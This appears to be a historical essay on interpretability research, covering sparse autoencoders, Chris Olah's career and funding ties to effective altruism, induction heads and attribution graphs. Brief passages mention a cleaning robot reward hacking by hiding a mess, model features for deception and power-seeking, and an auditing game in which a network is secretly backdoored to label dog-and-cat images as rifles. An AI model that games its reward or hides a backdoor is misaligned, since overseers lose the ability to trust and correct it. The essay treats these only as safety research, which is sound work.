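*Toy Models of Superposition* listed three ways to deal with superposition: train models that have none, find a dictionary for an ordinary model after training, or combine the two. Bricken and colleagues report that Anthropic tried all three and gave up on the first. They had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

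They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose one of four equally common features, A to D, is present at any time, and each is followed by a different word. A single neuron can only be on or off. If it switches on for A alone, the model predicts A's word perfectly but otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it switches on for either A or B, the model always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that responds to two features.

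That left dictionaries. Classic algorithms for learning them were slow on large datasets, and the Anthropic team also worried that they might be too powerful, and find features in the activations that the network itself could not use. A sparse autoencoder is a simpler approximation. It is a small network that takes an activation vector x, computes a coefficient for every entry in the dictionary, and rebuilds the vector from those coefficients. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, define it as

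c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

and train it to minimise the loss

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ cᵢ

Each row of M is the direction of one dictionary feature, and the coefficients in c give how strongly each feature is active. The reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The sparsity loss, α Σ cᵢ, is the sum of the coefficients multiplied by a constant α, which sets its weight relative to the reconstruction loss. Every row of M has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the sparsity loss by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller, without using fewer features.

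With the three directions from the earlier example as the dictionary, α at 0.1 and an activation vector of (1, 0), the coefficients (1, 0, 0) reconstruct the vector exactly. So do (2, 1, 1), because the first components sum to 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 and the second components cancel. The reconstruction loss is zero in both cases, but the sparsity loss is 0.1 with one active feature and 0.4 with three, so training favours the simpler description.

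The penalty makes the autoencoder understate how strong a feature is. Coefficients of (0.95, 0, 0) have a total loss of 0.0025 + 0.095 = 0.0975, slightly less than the 0.1 for the exact answer. The penalty can also favour dictionary entries for combinations of features. When A and B are both present, describing the vector with two features incurs a penalty of 0.2, but a separate entry for "A and B together" could reduce it to 0.1. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. They suspected that the penalty might be partly responsible, though they thought the model really does make some of these distinctions.

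By the end of 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company, had tried a sparse autoencoder in response to *Toy Models of Superposition*. It recovered features almost identical to the true ones on artificial data, but the results on a small language model were inconclusive.

### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Two 2023 papers, one by Cunningham and colleagues and one by Bricken and colleagues, appeared within weeks of each other and reported clearer results on language models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then applied the method to a model Anthropic was selling to the public.

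| | Model | Features in the dictionary | Who judged the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Mainly Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, small open models | 1,024 for vectors of 512 numbers in the main comparison | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 |
| Bricken and colleagues | A one-layer model with 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072, with most attention to a dictionary of 4,096 | One of the authors, without knowing which were features; also Claude |
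| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | About 1 million, 4 million and 34 million | Claude 3 Opus, with manual checks |

Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description of each feature from texts that activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activations on other texts. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. On average, the features scored higher than single units, random directions and two standard statistical methods, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the last layer. The scores themselves were modest, ranging from −0.11 to 0.57 for the first five features in one dictionary.

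The researchers also tried activation patching with dictionary features, using a task in which the model had to complete a sentence with the right name. They needed fewer patches than with directions from principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data. But the dictionaries lost a lot of information. Replacing the original vectors in one layer with rebuilt ones raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40. When the researchers varied α, they found no natural balance between accuracy and sparsity, which suggested to them that there may be no single correct dictionary.

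Adam Jermyn, the judge in Bricken and colleagues' study, scored how interpretable 162 features and neurons were at several strengths of activation, which matters because many neurons seem to have one meaning if you look only at their strongest responses. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 meant that Jermyn could not guess what the neuron was for. The median score was 12 for the features and 0 for the neurons.

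One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the text on which the feature was active. Raising the feature's activation made the model write Arabic, and no single neuron served the same function. As a control, the team shuffled the model's weights and learned another dictionary, which contained many features for single words but few other interpretable ones. The 4,096-feature dictionary kept 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to predicting text.

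Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries contained much more abstract features. One responded to errors in computer code in several programming languages but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When Templeton and colleagues set this feature to a high value, the model reported an error in correct code. When they raised a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Other features responded to deception, flattery and the pursuit of power, though the team warned that a model can represent lying without being inclined to lie.

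These interventions are good evidence that the model uses the features, but the hand-picked examples are weak evidence about the dictionary as a whole. A random sample of 100 features did score better than 100 neurons. Yet in a test on ten million words or parts of words, 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary were never active, compared with 2 per cent in the smallest. The largest dictionary therefore had only about 11 times as many active features as the smallest, despite being 32 times as large.

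### Which steps effective altruist support affected

Olshausen and Field published their model of vision 15 years before effective altruism had a name. Arora and colleagues had support from the US National Science Foundation, the Simons Foundation, the US Navy's research office and IBM, and Yun and colleagues worked at Facebook, Berkeley and New York University. Even the sparse autoencoder had already been used in academic language research, where Subramanian and colleagues applied one to word vectors. Bricken and colleagues cite that study and also credit Faruqui, Arora and Yun. In its summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic says the work builds on "neuroscience, machine learning, and statistics".

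Cunningham and colleagues had effective altruist support. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-making fund within effective altruism, supported one author, and Open Philanthropy supported another. Cunningham had help from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. OpenAI and the cloud company CoreWeave contributed computing power. The paper cites Olshausen and Field as well as Yun, but it names the Conjecture team's report, which had appeared on the Alignment Forum, as its direct motivation. As with the logit lens, part of the method's development came through the alignment community.

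The grants plausibly affected who ran the 2023 experiments and how soon, but they are an unlikely source of the method, given its history and Anthropic's simultaneous work on the same idea. Without the grants, the field would have lost an independent confirmation. Bricken and colleagues, who had studied only a one-layer model, wrote that other groups' results on larger models made them more confident in their own. The grant-funded research also supplied Anthropic with people, since Cunningham co-wrote *Scaling Monosemanticity* eight months later.

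How independent the Anthropic papers were depends on the company's finances, and *Toy Models of Superposition* names no funder. The paper says that much of its authors' interest came from the hope that a complete list of a model's features would let people rule out behaviour such as deliberate deception. That concern about AI safety is not in itself a tie to effective altruism, but it is a very different motive from wanting to explain vision.

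### Tests against simple probes

If dictionary features correspond to real concepts, they should help with practical tasks. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used in training, where a classifier built on meaningful features should have an advantage. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations did better than the feature-based classifier and used much less compute. The team paused its basic research on sparse autoencoders.

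Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probing under a wider range of difficult conditions, and on average the autoencoders again did worse than simple classifiers. The autoencoders had seemed promising for other jobs, such as spotting poor-quality data, until the researchers found simple methods that did equally well. "We were initially tricked by promising results", they wrote in a forum post, *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adding that they had wanted the autoencoders to do better. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies, so the results are not fully independent. Nanda supervised the second through MATS, which had also helped Cunningham develop the method.

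Peng, Movva and colleagues replied in a 2026 position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They accept that autoencoders may be less effective for acting on concepts that researchers already know, which is what the negative results had tested. But a probe needs labelled examples of a concept, and nobody can label a concept they haven't thought of. Bricken and colleagues had found such a concept. Their one-layer model had three features for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and one of them unexpectedly responded specifically to strings that encode ordinary text.

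This defence is reasonable, but it works only if the discovered features are really in the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), casts doubt on that. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading types of autoencoder found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. Templeton and colleagues reported that their dictionaries explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that figure is therefore weak evidence that they found the right features. In 2022 the Conjecture team recovered the features in its artificial data almost perfectly, so success in such tests depends heavily on how researchers construct them. For a single feature, interventions like those with the bridge remain better evidence than any overall score.

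Researchers still use sparse autoencoders. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, from March 2026, calls them a "scalable method" for finding interpretable features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey from October 2026, cites applications ranging from removing knowledge from models to improving search.

A dictionary is not enough to achieve the original aim of reading algorithms off the weights, because superposition affects weights as well as activations. In the three-feature example, a later neuron meant to respond only to A reads the layer with weights of 1 and 0. This also gives it a weight of −0.5 from B and from C, which serves no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such weights a central issue for anyone who wants to understand a model's circuits in general. Anthropic had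 turned to attribution graphs, which trace the model's computation on a single example, mainly to avoid these weights.

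## Links with effective altruism before Anthropic

Chris Olah worked on DeepDream, *Feature Visualization* and *Zoom In*, so premise 2, on the founders' motives, pay and publishing, depends more on him than on anyone else. Olah had known Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, since 2012 or 2013, and was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers by 2016.

Ties like these can mean different things. Personal acquaintance may explain who worked with whom, but little else. A shared worry about AI may explain why people chose the same problem, and it counts against premise 2 if they got the worry from the movement. If one person took an idea from another, that would count against premise 1 as well.

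### Curiosity and concern about safety

Olah won his Thiel Fellowship in 2012 and spent about a year of it on 3D printers. One of his friends was Dario Amodei, then a graduate student who gave much of his stipend to the charity evaluator GiveWell. Through Amodei, he had dinner with Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, and explained his plan to write free software for designing printable objects. Karnofsky told him the project had little value except to develop Olah's skills. Olah told this story in 2021 and said that the remark had annoyed him at the time, though he later appreciated it.

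By his own account, Olah's interest in machine learning came from a seminar that Michael Nielsen ran in Toronto while writing a textbook on neural networks. Olah became obsessed with the fact that networks could do things nobody knew how to program, and that nobody knew how they did them. The dinner was not the moment when effective altruism steered him into AI, and Karnofsky did not suggest machine learning.

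That is a recollection from about eight years later. The best evidence from closer to the time is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt*, the notes from two discussions with Karnofsky in March and April 2015. Karnofsky wanted to learn about machine learning and find out where a philanthropist might be useful. Amodei, by then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, and Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford, were already Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers, a title Olah does not have in the notes.

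He was already trying to understand what happens inside neural networks more than a year before Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority, so no grant from that programme can have started the work. He had begun with networks that had so few neurons per layer that he could draw how each layer reshaped the data. At Google he had developed techniques for larger networks and applied them to the company's own models, including a translation system. He also had other interests, and his most recent project concerned networks that change their structure in response to the input.

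The notes define transparency as letting a programmer understand the reasoning behind a network's predictions. They group it with fairness and calibration as goals that got much less attention than accuracy. The part on philanthropy advises worrying less about speeding up machine learning and more about making sure that important problems, such as "transparent AI", get enough attention.

Here the researchers were advising the funder, which is evidence against Open Philanthropy having given Olah the idea. The evidence is limited, because two of the three speakers were already advisers rather than outsiders, and the notes do not attribute the advice about transparency to any one speaker. According to the notes, some grantees of the Future of Life Institute were also working on transparent AI, so the subject had some charitable support by then, though the money was mostly Elon Musk's.

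By 2016 Olah was publicly working on safety. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five ways in which an AI system could cause accidents, mostly using an imaginary cleaning robot:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
- **Reward hacking:** it covers up a mess, because its reward depends on not seeing any.
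- **Scalable oversight:** it has to learn what it may throw away without asking its owner about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** it should try out new ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned in a factory are dangerous in an office.

Amodei and Olah were joint first authors of this research agenda for AI safety. Interpretability is not one of its five problems, but appears near the end, under the name "transparency", in a list of related topics that also includes privacy and fairness.

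*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, four of whom were, in Karnofsky's words, "friends and technical advisors" of Open Philanthropy. In a post with the same title, Karnofsky (2016) recommended the paper as a guide to the research that Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. Despite these ties, Amodei and colleagues distanced themselves from what they called the "futurist community", in which they included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They thought that extreme scenarios about superintelligence could lead to needlessly speculative discussion, and wanted problems that researchers could test on current systems.

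Olah (2016) took the same position in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the announcement on Google's research blog. He wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that concerns about safety had to be based on real machine learning research. He didn't mention effective altruism or interpretability. The post is good evidence of his thinking at the time, although one wouldn't expect him to discuss his moral commitments on a company blog.

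Amodei and colleagues did acknowledge, however, that MIRI had already studied a few of their topics in a more philosophical way, and that informal essays by two of the paper's authors had inspired parts of the text. This intellectual debt concerns accidents and badly specified goals, not how to read a network's weights.

The source of Olah's worry about AI is less clear. Amodei and Steinhardt had met MIRI with Karnofsky in 2013, around the time Olah took up machine learning. In an early review of AI risk, Open Philanthropy quoted Steinhardt's concern that people might lose the ability to "meaningfully understand or intervene in" increasingly complex systems, which is a safety argument for interpretability. Olah may well have first encountered such arguments through friends close to the movement. In 2021 he gave safety and curiosity as his two reasons for the work. His account of the seminar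 suggests that curiosity came first, but by 2016 people around effective altruism may have influenced his motives.

### The Distill Prize

Olah lived on the Thiel Fellowship, then on a two-year Google internship offered by Jeff Dean, a senior engineer there, and then on salaries from Google and OpenAI. None of his employers was an EA-funded group. However, Open Philanthropy made two grants in March 2017 that were closely related to his work.

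One was for a prize for clear explanations of machine learning. In the 2015 conversation, Olah had complained that researchers had little incentive to explain things well, and two years later he helped found the journal Distill to address this, with the prize as a companion project. According to Distill, the prize had an initial endowment of $125,000 from Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, and each award would be about $10,000. The prize was legally separate from the journal, which neither funded nor awarded it.

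Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* puts its own contribution at $25,000, or 20 per cent of the endowment, enough for two and a half awards. Its staff also agreed to administer the prize. They estimated what would have happened without the funding:

- a 60 per cent chance that the prize would run equally well
- a 30 per cent chance that it would run less well
- a 10 per cent chance that it would not happen

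Few funders publish an estimate like this, and it allows a rough calculation of how much the grant mattered. Give a well-run prize a value of 1, a worse-run prize a value of q, and no prize a value of 0. Without the grant, the expected value is 0.6 + 0.3q, so the grant adds

1 − (0.6 + 0.3q) = 0.4 − 0.3q

If a worse-run prize is half as good, the grant adds 25% of the prize's value. It adds at most 40%, if a worse-run prize is worthless, and at least 10%, if it is just as good. These figures may be slightly low, because Open Philanthropy's staff expected their help with administration to be valuable too. The figures are also guesses by the people who made the grant. Funders are usually tempted to exaggerate their own importance, but Open Philanthropy thought the prize would most likely have gone ahead just as well without it.

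Open Philanthropy funded a quarter of the value of the prize, not Distill itself or the research it published. It thought that clearer explanations might make machine learning more interpretable over time, but this was "not a major consideration" in its decision. It also hoped to encourage a culture in which researchers fully understood how their systems worked, which might prevent undesirable side effects. Finally, it wanted to get to know researchers who wrote clearly, since they might also be more willing to think about the risks of advanced AI.

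That second hope fits less well with the independence claim, because it suggests that Open Philanthropy saw the circle around Distill as a place to find people for its own cause, four years before it asked for proposals on mechanistic interpretability. But the plan only makes sense if that circle already existed and mostly wasn't working on AI risk. The grant is therefore good evidence that the funder was interested in these researchers, but not that they depended on it.

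### The $30 million for OpenAI

The second grant, 1,200 times as large, went to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy (2017) awarded it $10 million a year for three years in general support. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had responded by proposing this broader grant. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

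In explaining the grant, Open Philanthropy didn't mention interpretability or Olah, who was still at Google. The grant's only possible connection to interpretability is through the later budget of OpenAI's Clarity team, which Olah was leading by 2019. The funding lasted three years, until about when *Zoom In* appeared, so some of it may have paid for early work on circuits.

When a donor gives a laboratory general support, there is no good way to find out whether a particular team depended on the money. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory spends $50 million a year, of which one donor gives $10 million, and a small team costs $2 million. An accountant could assign a fifth of the team's costs, or $400,000, to the donor. But if the donor left, the managers might close the team first, or they might keep the whole team and cut something else. The accountant's figure would be the same in both cases.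 Open Philanthropy was comfortable with the share of OpenAI's funding it was providing and noted that OpenAI had significant income from other sources, which makes it less likely that the Clarity team depended on the grant.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the grant's benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. One of its aims was to help create places in industry where people could do technical work on AI safety, and Olah's team looks like the kind of result it wanted. Olah later said that he left Google to build a group around his own approach to interpretability, and that he, his manager and Dean had agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for it.

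Karnofsky's presence may have improved OpenAI, but the evidence is weak. Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned" when it made the grant, so it did not have to persuade them to care about safety. Brockman, one of those leaders, had already supported Olah's projects by helping to fund the Distill Prize.

None of the $30 million can be tied specifically to interpretability, but the Clarity team worked for an organisation that an effective altruist funder had helped finance and govern. Premise 2 is therefore weaker for Olah's time at OpenAI than for his time at Google, where he worked on feature visualisation.

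### Advisers and friends

Olah became an adviser himself sometime between the conversations of spring 2015 and the summer of 2016. That September, MIRI (2016) announced a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy and named the four technical advisers who had worked on *Concrete Problems*: Olah, Amodei, Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley.

Open Philanthropy had used all four as advisers when it judged MIRI's research, which at the time was mostly mathematical work on how an ideal reasoning system should behave. Two advisers reviewed each of four papers in detail, and then all the advisers met Karnofsky and his staff for a day. They generally didn't think solving the problems MIRI was studying would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning, the use of large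 neural networks. The group compared the total output to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI about a third of the yearly amount it had considered giving.

Open Philanthropy considered MIRI part of the effective altruism community, so Olah, then a Google researcher, was helping a funder close to the movement decide how much to give one of the movement's own organisations. It is unclear whether the advisers were paid. Olah's own opinion of MIRI is also unclear, because the published reviews are anonymous.

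The advisers' tie to Open Philanthropy is also evidence of their independent judgement, because they came from machine learning and changed what an effective altruist funder thought. They all favoured research on real neural networks over the kind of theory that had dominated the AI safety community until then. Open Philanthropy also relied heavily on its technical advisers when it identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the most promising laboratories to work with.

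In such a small circle, this advice was hard to separate from friendship. When it announced the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Daniel Dewey, whom Olah and colleagues thanked in two of their Distill articles, investigated the prize grant and helped with the review of MIRI. There seem to be no similar documented links for Alexander Mordvintsev, who made the first DeepDream images, or Shan Carter, who co-founded Distill. The documented links mainly involve Olah, so they provide little evidence about his collaborators' motives.

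Olah does not seem to have publicly called himself an effective altruist or denied being one, but he took an interest in the movement. In 2021, he recalled trying to talk about effective altruism with his colleagues at Google, who seemed confused. In the same interview, he said that leaving university to support a man whom the police had wrongly accused of making bombs was altruistic but not especially effective. He has been more explicit about religion, and Fortune (2026) described him as a "self-declared atheist" when he spoke at the Vatican that spring. His own statements suggest that he was sympathetic to effective altruism and close to several people involved in it, but they are not enough to count him as a member.

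### What Olah told the alignment community

Before 2020, Olah and his colleagues published mainly in Distill, on Google's research blog and on personal websites. The alignment community got its first full account of his views on safety from somebody else. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, summarised a long exchange with Olah about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, warned that the post was his own interpretation. It gives four ways in which interpretability could help, in Olah's order of importance:

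1. **Auditing.** Developers could inspect a system before releasing it, and start again if it had learned something dangerous. The Clarity team practised with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it labelled any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher had to find the change without looking at the network's mistakes.
2. **Deliberate design.** Researchers who understood why their models worked could build them on principle instead of by trial and error. Ignorance about the rest of a model would also start to look alarming.
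3. **Feedback on reasoning.** Trainers could reward a model for how it reached an answer, as teachers do when they ask pupils to show their work. Olah and colleagues had already raised this idea, and its risks, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.
4. **Microscope AI.** People could train a model on a large amount of data, read out what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves, so the AI would never act in the world. Olah thought this unlikely to compete with systems that do act.

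The most serious evidence against an independent motive is that by 2019 Olah had a detailed argument for why his research mattered to AI safety, and Distill was part of the plan. According to Hubinger, Olah wanted machine learning to value understanding over high benchmark scores, and he had founded the journal so that people could make careers out of such work. A sceptic could conclude that Distill had been a safety project from the start, though in 2017 Olah and Carter had given a narrower reason when they wrote about academic credit for interactive articles.

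The two reasons are compatible, though, and Hubinger was describing Olah's views two and a half years after the launch. The post also shows how far Olah's views were from those of the rest of the safety community. He stood out for believing that very thorough interpretability was possible at all. He hoped to recover readable code from a network, and he expected this code to be faithful to the network, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel. He also thought that networks would become easier to understand as they improved, at least up to about human level, because weak networks rely on confused concepts. InceptionV1, for example, was easier to interpret than an earlier, less accurate image network. He suggested recruiting new researchers from neuroscience and systems biology, where people already knew how to study circuits in living things.

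In a comment under the post, Olah called it a pretty accurate description of his present views. This confirms that he held them in 2019, but not that he held them when he was starting out. He wrote that if the views seemed new to people in alignment, the credit belonged less to him than to a separate intellectual community loosely gathered around Distill. The idea of microscope AI, for instance, owed a great deal to Carter and Nielsen, and Nick Cammarata had coined the term. Olah added that not everyone in that community shared his opinions, especially on safety.

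Olah was not neutral, since he had helped to found Distill and was probably inclined to be generous to his friends. But he wrote this three years before the FTX collapse, and earlier publications support his account. Hubinger quoted a blog post in which Olah had already compared a network to a telescope, through which one learns about the stars as well as the lens, and also cited a Distill article by Carter and Nielsen with similar ideas. The alignment community was borrowing from the people around Distill, at least on microscope AI.

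In the same comment, Olah mentioned that he had signed up for the Alignment Forum to answer questions and that some of his colleagues planned to do the same, so they had apparently not been regular contributors before. A few months later, in March 2020, *Zoom In* appeared in Distill, and a post about it went up on LessWrong the same month.

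## Anthropic and the move to language models

In December 2020, nine months after *Zoom In*, Chris Olah left OpenAI with a group of colleagues to help start Anthropic. The research programme moved with him, and its focus shifted from image networks to language models. Anthropic's first investors included several people with close ties to effective altruism, so the company is an important case for premise 3, that effective altruist money and people arrived later.

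### Who left OpenAI

Anthropic's leaders were two former OpenAI vice-presidents, Dario Amodei (research) and his sister Daniela (safety and policy). According to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*, at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them.

Researchers from the Circuits thread moved to Anthropic, as Saphra and Wiegreffe write, but author lists suggest that the team did not move together. Of the five members of OpenAI's Clarity team, only Olah is among the 25 people who wrote Anthropic's first interpretability paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Gabriel Goh and Nick Cammarata appear only in the acknowledgements. Shan Carter of Distill came later and co-wrote Anthropic's 2025 work.

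The ideas in the 2021 paper grew out of a year of conversations between Olah, Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson and Neel Nanda. Of the four, only Olah had been on the Clarity team. He developed the foundations and discovered the paper's best-known mechanism, the induction head, so he was the main link between the two programmes.

The image research had already started to involve language. In March 2021 Olah and his former colleagues published a study of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. Olah told 80,000 Hours that one of its neurons responds to the colour yellow, to a picture of the word "yellow", and to the written words "lemon" and "banana".

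In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recalls that Anthropic's founders made interpretability a central part of the new company's direction and "crucially" focused it on language models. The 2021 paper gives a safety reason for this focus. Developers and users kept discovering new capabilities in large models years after training, some of them harmful, and the researchers hoped to anticipate such problems by reading a model's computations.

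### Where an attention head looks and what it copies

Large language models are transformers, which have a very different design from InceptionV1. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one. Every layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. Layers of neurons process each token separately, while attention layers, which contain several attention heads working in parallel, move information between tokens.

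Because each layer only adds to the stream, information stays there unless a later layer removes it. If an early head writes the number 2 into one entry of the vector, and a head ten layers later reads that entry with a weight of 3, the effect is 6, as if a weight connected the two heads directly. Researchers can calculate such connections between any two layers by multiplying the layers' weights.

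Neurons also have to share space in the stream, because halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has entries. The researchers therefore preferred to study the connections between components and avoided interpreting the stream itself.

They simplified the problem drastically by removing the neuron layers and using models with at most two attention layers. GPT-3, by comparison, has 96 layers of each kind. What a head adds to the vector of token i is then

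output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · W xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the vector of token j, and A(i, j) is the share of its attention that token i gives to token j. The shares add up to 1. W is a table of weights that determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. The head calculates the shares by using a separate table to compare the two tokens' vectors.

For example, suppose the third token gives 90 per cent of its attention to the first token and 10 per cent to the second, and W turns their vectors into (2, 0) and (0, 5). The head adds 0.9 × (2, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 5) = (1.8, 0.5).

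This division lets researchers study which tokens a head attends to separately from what it copies. In a one-layer model, they can expand both tables so that each entry relates one vocabulary token to another. With about 50,000 tokens, an expanded table has some 2.5 billion entries, far too many to read, but the largest ones showed that most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying.

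They also explained a mistake the model makes. In one head, the first table makes both "in" and "at" look back to an earlier "keep", and the second makes "keep" raise the probability of "mind" and "bay". This helps the model produce "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But the second table takes no account of which word is looking back, so the head must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind. The errors are trivial, but they are a good early example of deriving a model's failures from its weights, which the Circuits thread had hoped to do.

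Elhage and colleagues did not present the mathematics as new, noting that Dong and colleagues had already broken transformers down into the same paths and that the logit lens relies on the same additive structure. Academics had also been publishing studies of attention heads for years. Elhage and colleagues thought their contribution was the aim of explaining a whole model from input to output, so the paper is further evidence for premise 1.

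### How an induction head works

A one-layer model can copy an earlier word only if that word generally tends to follow the current one, while a two-layer model can copy whatever followed the current word the last time it appeared. If a text contains the name "Dursley" several times, the two-layer model can use the first appearance to complete later ones, even if the name never occurred in training.

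When a model has to predict the token after A B C A, B is a good guess because it followed A earlier. Two attention heads in different layers produce this guess together.

The head in the first layer always attends to the previous token, and adds a note of what that token was. The induction head, in the second layer, then compares the current token with all the notes. In this example, with invented numbers, a match scores 4 and anything else scores 0:

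| Position | Token | Note from the first head | Score for the final A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None | 0 |
| 2 | B | The token before was A | 4 |
| 3 | C | The token before was B | 0 |
| 4 | A | The token before was C | 0 |

Transformers turn scores into attention shares by raising e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, position 2 gets

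54.6 / (54.6 + 1 + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.95

The induction head then copies the tokens it attends to. Suppose full attention to a token would raise that token's score as the next word by 5. The head raises B's score by about 4.7, A's by 0.2 and C's by 0.1, so the model predicts B.

Without the note, the vector at position 2 contains only B, so the final A cannot be matched to that position. A model with one attention layer has no notes to compare, which is why these heads appear only in models with two or more.

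Elhage and colleagues tested a two-layer model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads attended to the right places even though the model could not rely on what it had learned about which words go together. The researchers later found a bug that had affected one of their diagrams. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to several preceding tokens, so the real circuit is a little more complicated than the one described above.

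The researchers had left out the neuron layers, which contain two thirds of an ordinary transformer's parameters. They made little progress on these layers and called this a major weakness of the work. They suspected the cause was superposition, the problem that later led Anthropic to sparse autoencoders.

### Induction heads and learning from context

Language models predict later words in a text better than earlier ones because they have more context. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads are responsible for most of this improvement, including in large models. They measured the improvement as the difference in a model's loss (its average prediction error) between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text.

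In models with more than one layer, the improvement happened suddenly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Before then it was under 0.15 nats, a unit of loss, and afterwards it was about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token a probability about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name appeared again. They became worse at "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

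Induction heads and the improvement may appear together because they have a common cause. For example, models may be learning to combine layers at all, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the model's design so that each token carried some information about the one before it, which made the first head unnecessary. They predicted that if induction heads cause the improvement, a one-layer model should now show it and larger models might show it sooner, and both predictions came true.

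Olsson and colleagues also removed heads from trained models, more than 50,000 times in all. In small models without neuron layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all the learning from context. This is strong causal evidence, but the researchers did not run the experiment on their largest models, for some of which they had only 15 snapshots of training. There is good evidence that induction heads contribute to learning from context in all 34 models studied. The evidence that these heads account for most of this learning in large models is much weaker, and the researchers themselves called it "preliminary and indirect".

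Two years later, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues wrote in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) that the evidence that induction heads exist was robust, but that researchers still knew relatively little about how varied the heads are and how they form.

### Tracing a single answer

The early papers explained mechanisms in very small models. By 2025, Anthropic's researchers were trying to explain particular answers from a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs, diagrams of the steps between one prompt and one answer.

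To make a graph, the researchers build a replacement for the model's neuron layers out of 30 million features, most of them inactive at any moment. For each prompt, they keep the original attention patterns fixed and add correction terms wherever the replacement differs from the real model. Then they calculate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the answer, delete weak connections, and group similar features by hand.

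One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence or worked out the state first. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". It also contained a direct path from "Dallas" towards "Austin".

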